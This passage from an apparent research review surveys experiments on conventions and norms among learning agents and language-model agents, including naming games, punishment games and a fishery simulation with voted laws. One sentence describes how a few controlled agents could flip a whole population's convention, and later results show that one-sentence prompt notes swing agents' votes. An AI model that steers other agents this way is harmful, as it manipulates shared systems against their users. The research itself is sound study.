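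Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan gave their agents 68 candidate rules for a world with apple fields, private territories and a river that gets polluted. One rule required agents in the role of cleaner to clean the river within 20 steps once it was more than 30% polluted. A newcomer watched three experienced agents that followed five of the rules. After 300 steps it had learned 83% of those five on average, but only 32% of the rules it believed in were among the five. Some of the mistakes were harmless, such as believing in a duty to clean at 40% pollution as well as at 30%. Others came from mistaking a coincidence for a prohibition. The cleaners kept the river fairly clean, so nobody ever moved while it was more than 55% polluted, and newcomers concluded that moving then was forbidden.

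The comparison with millions of steps is somewhat unfair, because these agents had a list of possible rules and a reasonably accurate model of their world, while the earlier agents started from pixels. In 2026, Li and colleagues tested language models on the newcomer's problem in NormGym, where newcomers see both compliance, which narrows down the possible rules, and sanctions, which show directly what the group forbids. The rules cover access to places, individual procedure, coordination and the sharing of resources. Even the best model often failed, which suggests inferring a rule remains difficult without a list of candidates.

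Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan also replaced old agents with newcomers that knew none of the rules. A ban on taking too many apples persisted even when agents lived for only 50 steps. Duties such as cleaning the river tended to disappear even when agents lived for 600 steps, because these duties came up less often and applied to only two of the six agents.

In a last experiment, groups of three learners began with no rules. From time to time, each learner picked a rule at random, weighted by its current beliefs, and acted as if that rule were in force. The others saw this, became slightly more confident that the rule was in force, and followed it more often. The groups converged on shared rules, many of which served no purpose. These pointless rules arose by accident, whereas Köster and colleagues had added theirs on purpose.

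No agent punished another in any of these experiments. The agents complied because their designers had made them lose reward whenever they broke a rule they believed was in force. The rules fail the third test because the other agents' behaviour gives an agent no reason to comply. At the store, an agent without the built-in penalty could take extra units indefinitely, and the others would only become less sure that a ban existed. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan point out that designers can often make machines want to comply. They accept that sanctions matter when a designer does not control the other agents, which is the usual situation on a road or in a market.

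### Warnings and hints

A sanction can also be much milder than a beam. Tzeng, Ajmeri and Singh (2024), in *Norm Enforcement with a Soft Touch*, simulated a pandemic among 100 agents, 30 of them infected at the start. The agents used Q-learning to choose between staying at home and going to a park, a café or a clinic. The designers supplied a norm that infected agents must stay out of public places. An agent that broke it could face forced quarantine, a direct warning that quarantine might follow, or a hint such as a cold reception. The chance of receiving some reaction was the same in every group that had them, and the results are averages over 20 runs:

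| Reactions | Healthy | Dead | Vaccinated | Infected agents at home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.3% | 41.0% | 82.4% | 61% |
| Quarantine only | 77.6% | 19.8% | 36.7% | 96% |
| Quarantine and warnings | 76.3% | 20.8% | 35.3% | 95% |
| Quarantine and emotions | 67.1% | 29.1% | 32.7% | 95% |
| Quarantine and hints | 97.5% | 2.1% | 93.6% | 99% |

Tzeng and colleagues conclude that hints work best, but the reason is unclear. In their model, a hint combines an emotional reaction with information about a possible future sanction. Emotions alone and warnings alone did no better than quarantine. At least 95% of infected agents stayed at home in all four groups with sanctions, so better compliance can't explain much of the difference in deaths, but vaccination varied far more.

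Tzeng and colleagues count vaccination as an emergent norm because more than 90% of agents in the last group chose it. By the tests used here, it is closer to a personal habit like brushing one's teeth, because a vaccine protects the agent that takes it and no agent reacted to those that were not vaccinated.

Warnings and hints might ease second-order free riding, since a witness loses less by giving a cold look than by fighting. The experiment does not test this, because the agents reacted automatically with fixed probabilities.

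### Who supplied the reason to punish?

In the following table, "learned" includes results of evolution and automated search.

| System | Content | Detection | Motive to comply | Sanction | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metanorms | Built in | Built in | Learned | Form built in, willingness learned | None |
| Sanctions between jobs | Learned | Built in | Learned | Amounts learned, use automatic | By the search program |
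| Berry taboos | Built in | Built in, by marks | Learned | Form and reward built in, use learned | None |
| Classifier Norm Model | Learned | Built in, by colours and a public record | Learned | Form and pseudoreward built in, use learned | Blocked by the freeze |
| Bayesian rule induction | Learned from a fixed list | Built in, since agents see all actions | Built in | None | Possible, as beliefs keep changing |
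| Pandemic reactions | Built in | Built in, with errors | Partly built in | Automatic | None |

Agents learned to punish in the berry taboo experiments and the Classifier Norm Model, but in both cases the designer had rewarded correct punishment. Willingness to punish spread without a direct reward only in Axelrod's model, where it usually disappeared again.

The pricing programs described in the first section are an exception, since nobody rewarded them specifically for punishing. They had two advantages that a witness at the store lacks. With few sellers, each one suffers much of the harm from a rival's price cut and has hardly anyone else to leave the punishing to. A seller can also punish by cutting its own price, which wins back some customers.

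### When should such a norm last?

A norm is stable if following it is each agent's best choice as long as the others follow it. *The fitness landscape of social norms in social dilemmas* (Puelma Touzel, 2026) builds on a 2019 theory by Bryce Morsky and Erol Akçay that formalizes this as a correlated equilibrium. Each agent sees a signal, and the norm prescribes an action for each signal. This is a correlated equilibrium if no agent can gain by disobeying, given what it can infer from its own signal about the others' actions.

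Traffic lights are the standard example. Two drivers meet at a junction. If both stop, each gets 3. If only one goes, that driver gets 3.5 and the other gets 1. If both go, they crash and get 0. The lights never show green to both drivers, and they show red to both with probability *b*. When one driver sees red, the other also has red with probability *q* = 2*b*/(1 + *b*). Stopping is then worth 3*q* + (1 − *q*) and going is worth 3.5*q*, so stopping is at least as good if *q* is no more than 2/3, which requires *b* to be at most 1/2. At *b* = 1/2, each driver averages 2.63, compared with 2.33 if they ignore the lights and each choose at random with the equilibrium probabilities.

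A signal can support less cooperation when the temptation to go is stronger. For example, if going while the other stops is worth 4 instead of 3.5, *b* can be at most 1/3.

Puelma Touzel then let norms spread through a population according to how much reward they brought. When *b* was high, obeying the lights took over from most starting points. When it was lower, the opposite rule, to go on red and stop on green, also took over from a sizeable share of them. A norm can therefore be stable even when a different one would have been stable too, as with the choice of berry colour.

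At the store, no signal is enough until sanctions have changed the payoffs. A signal could then help by designating one witness as the punisher. A single certain punishment of 5 deters taking, and the witnesses lose 2 in total instead of the 8 they would lose if all four punished. But the designated witness still needs an incentive worth more than 2 to punish, which could be a reward, a pseudoreward or the threat of punishment under a metanorm.

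This reason also has to persist once everyone follows the norm. In Puelma Touzel's example, the payoffs are fixed and signals keep arriving, so every driver keeps meeting situations where the norm matters. At a store where nobody overdraws, the witnesses have nothing to punish, so they may lose the habit of punishing or forget what the offence was, as happened with metanorms and possibly with the classifier that never froze.

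More recently, in *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?* (2026), all agents optimise rewards predicted by a shared model, which researchers train on preferences that reflect a goal for the whole group. In social dilemmas, these agents learned to hold back when resources were scarce, without any agent having to give up reward to punish another. However, this only works for agents that use the shared model. If the owner of one of the five agents at the store left the model out, that agent would gain 3 by taking an extra unit, and the other four would not have learned how to respond.

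## Do language-model agents form conventions or recall them?

The learners that settled on a side of the road started out knowing nothing about roads, but language models are trained on a great deal of human writing, including descriptions of conventions and of experiments on how they form. When a group of language-model agents agrees on a word, the agreement may have formed through their interactions, or each agent may have already learned the answer in training. Most research on this question uses versions of the naming game, in which agents meet in pairs and have to settle on a shared name.

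### A naming game for language models

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025), ran the game with groups of 24 agents that all used the same model. The prompt describes a "partnership game" in which Player 1 and Player 2 each pick a letter from a list at the same time. Both gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they differ. The model has to choose Player 1's letter with the goal of maximising Player 1's own points. The prompt also lists the agent's last five meetings, with both players' letters and the points.

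The prompt describes 100 rounds with one partner and never mentions a group, but the program draws a new random pair from the population each time. The program also shuffles the list of letters for each agent at each meeting, so agents can't coordinate by all picking the first one.

Groups running each of the four models settled on a single letter when they had ten to choose from. Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so within 15 population rounds (a unit that scales with group size), while the older Llama 2 took longer. In further tests, Llama 3 groups of up to 200 agents agreed about as quickly, and others also agreed when they could choose from the whole alphabet.

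### Preferences that a first choice doesn't reveal

Groups that could use the whole alphabet always settled on A. This needs little explanation, since single agents with an empty memory already preferred A by a wide margin. The more surprising results came from a choice between Q and M, where single agents had no clear preference:

| Model | First choices that were M | Groups that settled on M | Committed agents needed to overturn M | Committed agents needed to overturn Q |
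|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 50.1% | 36 of 40 | 16 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Llama 3 70B | 48.7% | 40 of 40 | 6 of 48 | 1 of 48 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 50.8% | 40 of 40 | 10 of 24 | none |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 of 40 | 5 of 24 | 5 of 24 |

Flint Ashery and colleagues call this tendency collective bias. It is clear in the Llama models. Claude's 26 to 14 split is weaker evidence, because 40 tosses of a fair coin produce a split at least that uneven about 8% of the time.

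The bias comes from how agents respond to their memories. After one meeting, a Llama 3.1 agent nearly always repeats its letter if it matched and switches if it didn't, whichever letter it played. The preference for M appears at the third meeting. An agent that played Q when its partner played M, then M when its partner played Q, goes back to Q 45% of the time. With the letters swapped, it goes back to M 85% of the time. Averaged over the likely histories, agents choose M 56% of the time at their third meeting, and each agent that does so makes M a slightly better choice for the others.

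A researcher could therefore find the bias in a single agent by giving it made-up histories. "Unbiased" here means only that the agent has no preference before it has any history. The group generates the histories in which the bias appears.

Such a preference matters more in larger groups. If agents independently chose M with probability 0.563, Q would have a majority in about 20% of groups of 24, 2% of groups of 240 and practically no group of 2,400. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2026) examines this effect in much larger populations by simulating agents that choose words with probabilities measured once in each model. According to Anagnou and Salge, repeated runs all produce the same convention above a threshold group size, which ranges from two agents to around ten thousand depending on the model and the pair of words. Interaction can also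 reverse a preference. In an example from *More different when AI agents work together study suggests* (City St George's), single Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more moved towards "gay".

### Committed minorities

To test how stable a convention was, Flint Ashery and colleagues filled every agent's memory with one letter and then introduced committed agents that always played the other. The last two columns of the table show how many committed agents it took to convert the rest. Claude's threshold of 21% is close to the 25% that an earlier experiment found among people. For the other models, the threshold depended heavily on which letter was already established. One committed agent in 48 was enough to turn a Llama 3 group from Q to M, and Llama 3.1 groups abandoned Q without any committed agents. Llama 2 needed 46% to overturn Q and 67%, a majority, to overturn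 M.

*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) ran a similar test on smaller open-weight models, with committed groups making up 10% to 40% of the population. Two models switched convention with a committed group of 20%, five needed at least 30%, and two never switched. None of the seven thresholds fell within the human range of 21–25%, although Bin Tareaf describes this comparison as coarse.

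The low thresholds create a security problem. Someone who controls a few agents on a shared platform could change what all the others do, and this would be much easier if the model had only a weak bias toward the current convention.

### The data-leakage objection

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, raised two objections. The first is that the simulation makes agreement trivial because its code prunes an agent's list of names to the last one that matched, which is the rule that produces agreement in the classical naming game. The second is that the training data probably includes papers on games like this one. If a model recognises the game, its agents may copy the behaviour described in those papers, and the result would look the same as a convention that emerged.

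Barrie and Törnberg tested whether models recognise the game by showing the rules to 14 of them, ten times each. Most identified a coordination game and recommended repeating a choice that had worked. Fewer, though still many, predicted that the players would converge. Barrie and Törnberg doubt that disguising the game would help, since a model can recognise the payoff structure under any labels. They would find an entirely new game more convincing. They add that people have a similar problem, because economics students are more likely than others to reach the textbook outcome in coordination games.

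Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, defend pruning as a standard part of the game. They argue that the question is how pairs that first succeed with different names end up with the same one. They also asked the models whether they were playing one opponent or a population, and the models always answered one opponent. A player who believes that should stick to the first name that works. If all the agents did so, the group would stay divided.

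The original data support them here. When a Llama 3.1 agent had matched once on Q and then met M, it switched to M 94% of the time. In the reverse case, it switched to Q 84% of the time. The agents did not follow the advice models gave Barrie and Törnberg. The earlier success was still in the prompt when the agents switched, so pruning alone doesn't determine what an agent does next.

The reply also cites the results on committed minorities. A group recalling a memorised outcome should keep its convention once formed, yet a few committed agents could overturn it. This argument counts against a memorised outcome, but it doesn't rule out a memorised method. Agents that had learned from a textbook to copy their last partner would also converge, and even a single committed agent would eventually overturn their convention.

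It therefore helps to test separately whether a model has memorised the name to choose, the way the game ends, or a method of playing. Meaningless labels, shuffled lists and repeated runs test for a memorised name. Changing what agents remember or whom they meet tests for a memorised ending. Changing the payoffs shows whether agents keep using a familiar method when it no longer works well.

### Do agents bring the name with them?

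In Bin Tareaf's basic version of the game, 24 agents chose from ten names, and ten of the twelve models formed conventions. Six did so within 50 meetings, the earliest point at which the test could detect a convention. Bin Tareaf kept full records for five of those six, and in all five, each of the first twenty meetings was a match. These agents had nothing to negotiate because they all chose the first name on the list.

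All the agents had seen the names in the same order. When Bin Tareaf gave each agent its own random order, the same five models needed 75 to 129 meetings to agree. They still converged on the same name as before, so they shared a preference for the name itself and also tended to pick the first item. Another model, Qwen2.5-7B, took 14 to 24 times as long as with a fixed order and agreed in only two of three runs.

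Bin Tareaf's simulation of the classical naming game took a median of 2,076 meetings to converge. The slowest language model that converged was about twice as fast, and the fastest was 28 times as fast. But the comparison depends on how the classical game is set up. Flint Ashery and colleagues' version, which used a fixed pool of names, closely followed the course of their language-model groups.

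They had shuffled the lists from the start. They also tested two other wordings of the prompt and pairs of random six-character strings between which single agents had no initial preference. Llama 3 groups still agreed, and still favoured one string of a pair. The models could not have learned from a published experiment which random string to choose, so the agreement must have arisen during the game.

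### Do agents bring the ending with them?

If agents were recalling a memorised outcome, they should reach it without knowing what their partners did. *Graph Feedback Controls Consensus and Clique Formation in Open-Weight Language-Model Populations* (Saab and Abdallah, 2026) tested this with ten agents and ten meaningless labels, such as "sol" and "vel". The study used five models, ranging from 1.1 billion to 32 billion parameters.

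Without a record of past meetings, none of 45 groups ended in agreement. When agents could see their last three or ten meetings, all 90 groups agreed at least briefly. In a separate check, Saab and Abdallah left the history in the prompt but removed the partners' labels, and agreement disappeared again. Agents therefore use what their partners do, so a memorised ending cannot be the whole explanation. These results don't rule out a memorised method, because it would also need a history to work on.

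Agreement did not always last. One comparison ran groups of Qwen2.5-14B agents and groups of Qwen2.5-32B agents 72 times each, and every run reached agreement. The 14B groups later lost it in every run, and only 31 runs ended in agreement. The 32B groups lost it in three runs and recovered each time. One difference is that the 14B model gives far more weight to the latest meeting. When the latest partner had used one label and the two before had both used another, the 14B model favoured the latest label in 92% of tests, compared with 25% for the 32B model.

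Agreement also depends on which agents meet. Saab and Abdallah tried a program that pairs agents only if they have similar preferences among the labels. Under this rule, groups of Qwen2.5-32B agents with a memory never agreed in 126 runs, even though every agent had a partner in every round. Under each of the other pairing rules, they agreed in all 18 runs. Mixing models can also prevent agreement. In one mixed population, agents running Yi met agents running other models about a thousand times but adopted their labels only 1.5–3.0% of the time. Groups with this mix repeatedly ended with eight agents using "sol" and two using "vel", although Yi agents agree among themselves.

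Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026), in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, used one model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, and varied the network and memory length over 432 runs. Each of the 16 agents could meet only three neighbours. In the "centralised" networks, neighbours tended to form clusters, while in the "decentralised" ones, a few steps connected any two agents.

| Meetings remembered | Matches at the end, decentralised | Matches at the end, centralised | Meetings until settled, decentralised | Meetings until settled, centralised |
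|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.6% | 94.2% | 419 | 926 |
| 10 | 85.2% | 89.1% | 615 | 190 |

A group had "settled" once the number of letters in use had stopped changing much, even if several letters remained. With a long memory, centralised groups settled quickly because each cluster soon agreed on its own letter and kept it. The agents connecting the clusters matched least often because their neighbours followed different conventions. Similarly, two conventions could persist indefinitely among the simple learners on networks of hubs.

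The prompt did not tell the agents which network they were in. If the model had only been reproducing the statement that such groups converge, the agents would not have produced one letter in some networks and several in others.

### Do agents bring the method with them?

Language-model agents very probably form conventions, at least in part, rather than only recalling them. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert found that fictitious play, a rule based on partners' past choices, fitted the agents' choices better than a rule based on the agent's own past payoffs. They also gave 240 of the recorded histories to two models from other companies. Of the ten available letters, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the same one as Gemini in 95.4% of cases, and GPT-4o-mini did so in 94.2%.

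Models from three companies therefore play this game in nearly the same way. Shared training data could explain the similarity, but the prompt is a simpler explanation. It tells the agent to analyse its recent history and decide which letter is most likely to succeed next, which is almost a description of fictitious play. Flint Ashery and colleagues' prompt is less specific, but it also tells the agent to examine the history explicitly.

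Changing a game's payoffs can reveal that a model is following a memorised method, and Bin Tareaf found clear cases in other games. In one game, a responder could accept a share of 100 points or reject it and receive 40. Of the twelve models, only the one trained for reasoning began accepting at the right point. Qwen3-32B rejected offers up to 30 and accepted 33 and 37, which is roughly how people usually behave when rejection pays nothing. In a repeated game where cooperation always paid best, the same model never defected in the first nine rounds but defected in 32% of final rounds, as players often do in the standard version.

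For the naming game, the corresponding test rewards agents for choosing different names. An agent that understands the payoffs should avoid its partner's likely choice, while one that follows a script should keep matching. Bin Tareaf reports that this change did not reverse the finding that conventions form. If the agents kept matching even though it lost them points, that would be evidence that they were following a script or copying regardless of reward.

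Details unrelated to the game can also change the result. Describing an agent's character in a table instead of a sentence reduced the share of Phi-3 groups that formed a convention from 90% to zero. Giving Llama 3.1 8B agents a self-interested character raised the share of their groups that did so from zero to 100%. A result from one prompt and one model therefore doesn't reliably predict the result from another.

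### A thousand agents without a reward

Language-model agents can also agree when they gain nothing by it. ScienceAlert's *1000 AI agents started agreeing without anyone telling them to* describes an experiment published in *Science Advances* in 2026. An earlier version appeared in De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*. Half the agents start with one of two meaningless options and half with the other. The program then picks one agent at a time, shows it a list of all the others with their current choices, and asks which option it wants to support. The prompt includes no offer of a reward, no record of earlier rounds and no request to agree.

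De Marzo and colleagues describe the lead of the first option by *m*, which is +1 if everyone supports it, −1 if nobody does, and 0 if support is equal. In nearly all the models they tested, the probability that an agent chose the first option was close to

P(m) = ½·[tanh(βm) + 1]

where tanh is an S-shaped curve from −1 to +1. The number β, the "majority force", measures how strongly an agent follows the majority. Suppose 60% of agents support the first option, so that *m* is 0.2. At β = 1, the next agent chooses that option with a probability of about 60%, and the lead doesn't grow. At β = 3.5, the probability is 80%, and the lead grows quickly.

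A group of *N* agents can reach full agreement in a reasonable time only if β exceeds about ½·log *N*, which is about 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. For most models, β falls as the group grows, so each has a critical size beyond which agreement becomes extremely unlikely. The estimated critical sizes were about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, β was well above the required level even at 1,000 agents, the largest group tested. In the earlier version of the paper, the average time to agreement for 1,000 agents came from a single run with GPT-4 Turbo.

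These agents could see everybody's choice, whereas agents in the naming game see only their own partners' choices. Flint Ashery and colleagues say that, strictly speaking, experiments that show agents the state of the whole group can't establish that local incentives alone lead to global agreement. De Marzo and colleagues' agents agreed without any incentives. Since an agent had no reason to prefer the majority's option, the result on Lewis's definition is conformity rather than a convention. Such conformity could still matter in practice. ScienceAlert gives the example of programming agents that keep choosing an inefficient function because it is already common in the code.

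### Names in open settings

Outside these games, agents have no fixed list of names and often no reason to agree on one. Shared names can still spread and change, as usernames on one wiki show. According to *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (2026), AI agents that edited the wiki had to pick a username without guidance, and they built their names from pieces, as in "Sector61ScoutJan12". Only 6% of the pieces were new. If 20% of the last thirty names contained "Scout", about 20% of newcomers used it too. The thirty names before those had much less influence.

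The agents thus copied pieces roughly in proportion to how common they were, like De Marzo and colleagues' agents at β = 1. This kind of copying gives the leading name no extra advantage, so names come and go by chance. The study compares the names to fashions, and the same model describes how the popularity of people's first names changes.

An earlier paper, *Spontaneous Emergence of Agent Individuality through Social Interactions in LLM-Based Communities* (2024), reported that hashtags spread among ten agents without instructions and interpreted this as a form of norm formation. But invented facts also spread through the group. The spread of a hashtag shows that agents repeat what they read, which is not enough to establish a shared standard.

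Many real groups include people as well as agents. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026), people and language-model agents repeatedly described things to one another. A small share of agents helped the group agree, because the agents adapted to the people's expressions. With an intermediate share, agreement became unstable, because neither side fully adapted to the other. With a large share, the group agreed strongly again, but on the agents' expressions.

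### What was left for the agents to settle

In the naming games, the designers supplied the list of names, the reward for matching and the memory of past meetings. Training and the prompt gave the agents a workable method, so they only had to settle on a name. In small groups with evenly matched names, they appear to have done this by interacting, since they needed to see one another's choices to reach agreement and separate runs could end with different names.

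When a model strongly favours one name or the group is very large, every run ends the same way. Anagnou and Salge classify this outcome as "social scaffolding" rather than a norm. The same model and the same two words can therefore produce a convention among 24 agents but a predetermined result among ten thousand.

Barrie and Törnberg's objection is strongest when these experiments are used as evidence about how human societies form conventions. If a model learned how to coordinate from papers about people, its agreement with those papers is only weak evidence that they are right. How the model learned to coordinate matters less for predicting what artificial agents will do. People also learn from others how to coordinate, and a driver who was taught to keep to the same side as everyone else is still following a convention.

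## Do language-model agents hold one another to norms?

An agent that uses the wrong name in a naming game loses points at once, so nobody has to enforce the right one. Restraint in drawing from a shared store lasts only if other agents notice when one takes too much and react in a way that changes what it does next. Language models can recognise bad behaviour and write a rebuke without special training. The experiments show less clearly whether rebukes change anyone's behaviour, and whether agents would enforce anything if a prompt had not given them a reason to.

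### A café with a smoking ban

In *Emergence of Social Norms in Generative Agent Societies*, Ren, Cui and colleagues (2024) built an early norm architecture for generative agents, which are language models with a written character, a memory and a daily plan. They put ten agents, running on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, in a café in the simulated town of Smallville for two simulated days. Some agents liked to smoke indoors, talk loudly or leave tips, and others objected. Three "norm entrepreneurs" started with five norms each and the goal of getting the others to adopt them. The other seven agents started with no norms.

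The architecture stores each norm as a record with its wording, its type (what people usually do, or what they ought to do), an importance score from 1 to 100, and two flags that show whether it is in force. Every step in a norm's life is a request to the language model:

| Step | What the prompts supply | What the model decides |
|---|---|---|
| Creation | A definition of a norm, a sample norm, and entrepreneurs whose characters already oppose smoking and noise indoors | The wording and importance of each norm |
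| Spreading, as speaker | An instruction to look for behaviour that conflicts with one's own norms. Entrepreneurs should then speak up | Whether an ordinary agent speaks up, and what it says |
| Spreading, as listener | An instruction to consider whether a conversation or observation calls for a norm | Which norm to take from it |
| Evaluation | Checks that the norm fits the conversation, is new, has the right type and contradicts no norm the agent already holds | Whether it passes |
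| Compliance | An instruction to make plans and take actions in line with accepted norms | The plans and actions |

In all five runs, every agent came to accept and follow the bans on smoking and noise, and tipping after meals also became the norm. One smoker, Carlos, put out his cigarette when a pregnant customer complained, but smoked again twelve minutes later. An entrepreneur then told him the café prohibited smoking. Carlos stored the ban as a norm of his own, obeyed it the next day, and reminded another smoker of it.

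Carlos changed his behaviour after he was rebuked for breaking a rule. This resembles a working norm, except that nobody could take anything from him and, once he had stored the rule, his planning prompt included an instruction to follow it. The prompts also supplied much of the norms' content. The creation prompt uses a ban on smoking indoors as its sample norm, the evaluation prompt includes keeping one's voice down in an example, and the compliance prompt includes tipping after lunch in its sample plan.

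Five agents favoured tipping and five opposed it, yet tipping prevailed every time. Ren and colleagues credit the three norm entrepreneurs, two of which supported tipping. Another possible explanation is that a planning prompt mentioned tipping to every agent.

The three main norms therefore fail two of the tests for an emergent norm, because designers specified their content and every run ended the same way. Agents did produce a few norms that nobody had written into their characters, such as maintaining a healthy environment. Still, the architecture is more useful for spreading a designer's norms through conversation than as evidence that agents would develop norms unprompted. A system called EvolutionaryAgent gives designers similar control through selection. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the designers choose the initial norms and the direction in which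 these should evolve, and agents that conform better are more likely to reproduce.

### Agents that punish the punishers

*Evolution of Social Norms in LLM Agents using Natural Language* (Horiguchi, Yoshida and Ikegami, 2024) let agents decide when to inflict real losses on one another. Seven GPT-4 agents took a test adapted from Axelrod's norms game. An honest agent scored about 50, cheating added about 30, and everyone then learned who had cheated. In the discussion that followed, any agent could spend 20 points to deduct 90 from another. Cheating therefore raised an agent's expected score only if the chance of being punished once was below one in three.

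The prompts assigned each agent a level of boldness and of vengefulness from 1 to 7. Groups with high levels of both punished the most, and groups with a low level of either seldom punished, so the amount of punishment largely followed the prompts. The behavior they punished was less predictable. Horiguchi and colleagues ran the bold and vengeful group ten times. In two runs, nobody punished anyone. In two others, an honest agent punished a cheater and another cheater retaliated. In two more, nearly everyone cheated, and agents accused those that had punished cheating of disrupting order, and punished them for it.

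In the runs Horiguchi and colleagues describe, agents punished witnesses that had punished cheaters. The paper presents this as the emergence of a metanorm, but it is almost the opposite of Axelrod's metanorm, under which agents punish witnesses that fail to punish cheaters. A group can have a norm against punishment, but this one would protect cheating. Self-interest could also explain the behavior, since every cheater stood to lose 90 points if the punishment of cheaters continued.

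The researchers then let the traits evolve for 40 generations, with higher scorers leaving more copies. Boldness and vengefulness both settled around intermediate values. In five more trials, they replaced the numbers with personality descriptions of about ten words, which the model rephrased from one generation to the next. Cheats soon disappeared in two trials but made up a large share of the group in another. Similar starting groups can reach different outcomes, but five trials are too few to estimate reliably how often each will occur.

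### Refusing to give and paying to punish

Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, studied a milder sanction, refusing to help. Twelve agents each started with 10 units. In every round, the program paired them at random, and one agent in each pair could give some of its units to the other, which received twice that amount. If every donor always gave everything, the average holding would be 15 after the first round and would double in each of the next eleven, reaching 30,720. But a donor always ends the round with more if it gives nothing, and it never meets the same partner again, so giving benefits it only if later donors reward it.

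Before deciding, a donor saw what its partner had last given and to whom, what that recipient had given before that, and so on for up to three rounds. The longer history helps donors recognise justified refusals. If A refuses to give to B because B is stingy, the next donor, seeing only that A gave nothing, may refuse A as well, punishing A for upholding the norm. When Vallinder and Hughes showed donors only one round, cooperation grew less among Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents and not at all among Gemini 1.5 Flash agents.

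After twelve rounds, the richer half of the agents survived. Six newcomers read the survivors' strategies and wrote their own, and this continued for ten generations. Claude agents became much more cooperative in three of five runs, GPT-4o agents became less cooperative in all five, and in several Gemini groups cooperation rose and then collapsed. In the successful Claude runs, the first generation gave away 50–54% on average, compared with 44% and 47% in the other two. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that cooperation grows only if a group starts out generous enough, although five runs are too few to establish this.

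In another version, a donor could also spend units to destroy twice as many of its partner's units. Average holdings rose among Claude agents, barely changed among GPT-4o agents and fell sharply among Gemini agents. Gemini agents punished in 14.29% of encounters, GPT-4o agents in 1.65% and Claude agents in 0.06%.

Claude agents punished so rarely that punishment itself is unlikely to have disciplined anyone. Each generation played the game twice, for a total of 144 encounters, so five runs of ten generations contained 7,200. At a rate of 0.06%, Claude agents punished about four times in total. The prompt's warning that others might punish them may have been enough to improve cooperation, or the improvement may be chance, because runs varied a lot. The experiment is good evidence that models differ in how readily they punish, but weak evidence that punishment made Claude agents cooperate.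 All three models date from 2024, so the ranking is now mainly of historical interest.

### A fishery whose agents write the law

In 2024, Piatti and colleagues introduced GovSim, a set of simulations in which language-model agents share a resource such as a fishing lake. After each round of fishing, the remaining fish double, up to a limit of 100 units. Starting with a full lake, five agents can together take 50 units every round indefinitely, because the remaining 50 grow back to 100. If they take 60 each round, they empty the lake in the third. The agents could talk between rounds, which helped them cooperate. Even so, all but the most powerful models failed to sustain the resource, and the best model sustained it in fewer than 54% of runs.

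GovSim's agents could promise restraint but could not bind one another to it. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) describes a version in which they can vote on binding laws. Each agent needs 7 units per round. If it catches less, it draws on its savings, and when those run out it starves and leaves the game. After fishing, agents can propose laws as short Python programs that set catch limits, impose fines, move money to or from a common treasury, or remove a member. The system tests each proposal on a copy of the world and shows the voters a summary of its effects. A law that wins a majority applies automatically in every later round.

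The agents write their norms and can revise them, while software detects breaches and applies sanctions. No agent has to use its own resources to punish others, so second-order free riding, in which agents leave the punishing to others, does not arise.

Rehm tested eight models, each five times in each setting. A run counted as a success if it lasted all twelve rounds and nobody starved:

| Setting | Sustainable catch by the end | Needed by five agents | Success without laws | Success with laws |
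|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abundance | 50 | 35 | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Duress | 32.5 | 35 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Fatal scarcity | 28 | 35 | 0% | 2.5% |

Under abundance, self-government raised the success rate by 22.5 percentage points, or nine runs out of 40. The p-value is 0.035 for this comparison alone but 0.211 after correcting for the six comparisons Rehm made, so chance remains a plausible explanation. A run counts as a success if nobody starved, even if the agents exiled a member, so a success doesn't always mean that the whole community survived.

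Under fatal scarcity, a sustainable catch of 28 feeds exactly four agents. The group could survive by removing one member early or by building up savings while fish were plentiful. The agents often proposed removal but seldom approved it. Across all three settings, laws whose summary named a victim made up 16.9% of proposals, but only 1.6% of these laws passed, compared with 35.4% of catch limits. Some rejections were probably sensible, because 91 of the 118 such laws proposed under fatal scarcity would have removed two or more agents, when removing one was enough if the lake was full.

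Support for removing an agent depended heavily on how the ballot presented the removal. Rehm took one law from an earlier run and varied when its removal would take effect. The law received 8.3% of votes when the summary showed a named agent leaving at once, and 54.7% when the removal would happen only in a later crisis, so that the summary showed no victim. About two-thirds of the voters mentioned the removal when they explained their votes, so they had not overlooked it. Adding a line that named the future victim reduced support to 32.6%.

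A one-sentence note could also reverse the agents' willingness to leave. Under fatal scarcity, agents voted for their own removal 34% of the time with no note, 91% when a note mentioned duty to the community and 2.5% when it told them to act in their own interest. Another note said that removal required a documented violation, public evidence and a prior warning, but the law in question provided none of these. This note lowered support for removing another agent by 28 points, compared with 10 points for a note that the removed agent would die. The 28-point drop is the closest the experiment comes to showing agents upholding a shared standard, though the standard came from the experimenter's note.

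Extended reasoning and a treasury that started with 100 units each raised success under fatal scarcity from 2.5% to 27.5%. With extended reasoning, agents proposed and passed more removals, and all eleven successful runs involved a removal. With the treasury, ten of the eleven successful groups kept all five members. Letting one agent enact laws without a vote raised success to only 15%, which was not a statistically significant improvement. The benefit of reasoning is surprising because reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 cooperated far less than some ordinary models in an earlier public goods game by Piedrahita and colleagues.

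### Hundreds of agents and separate users

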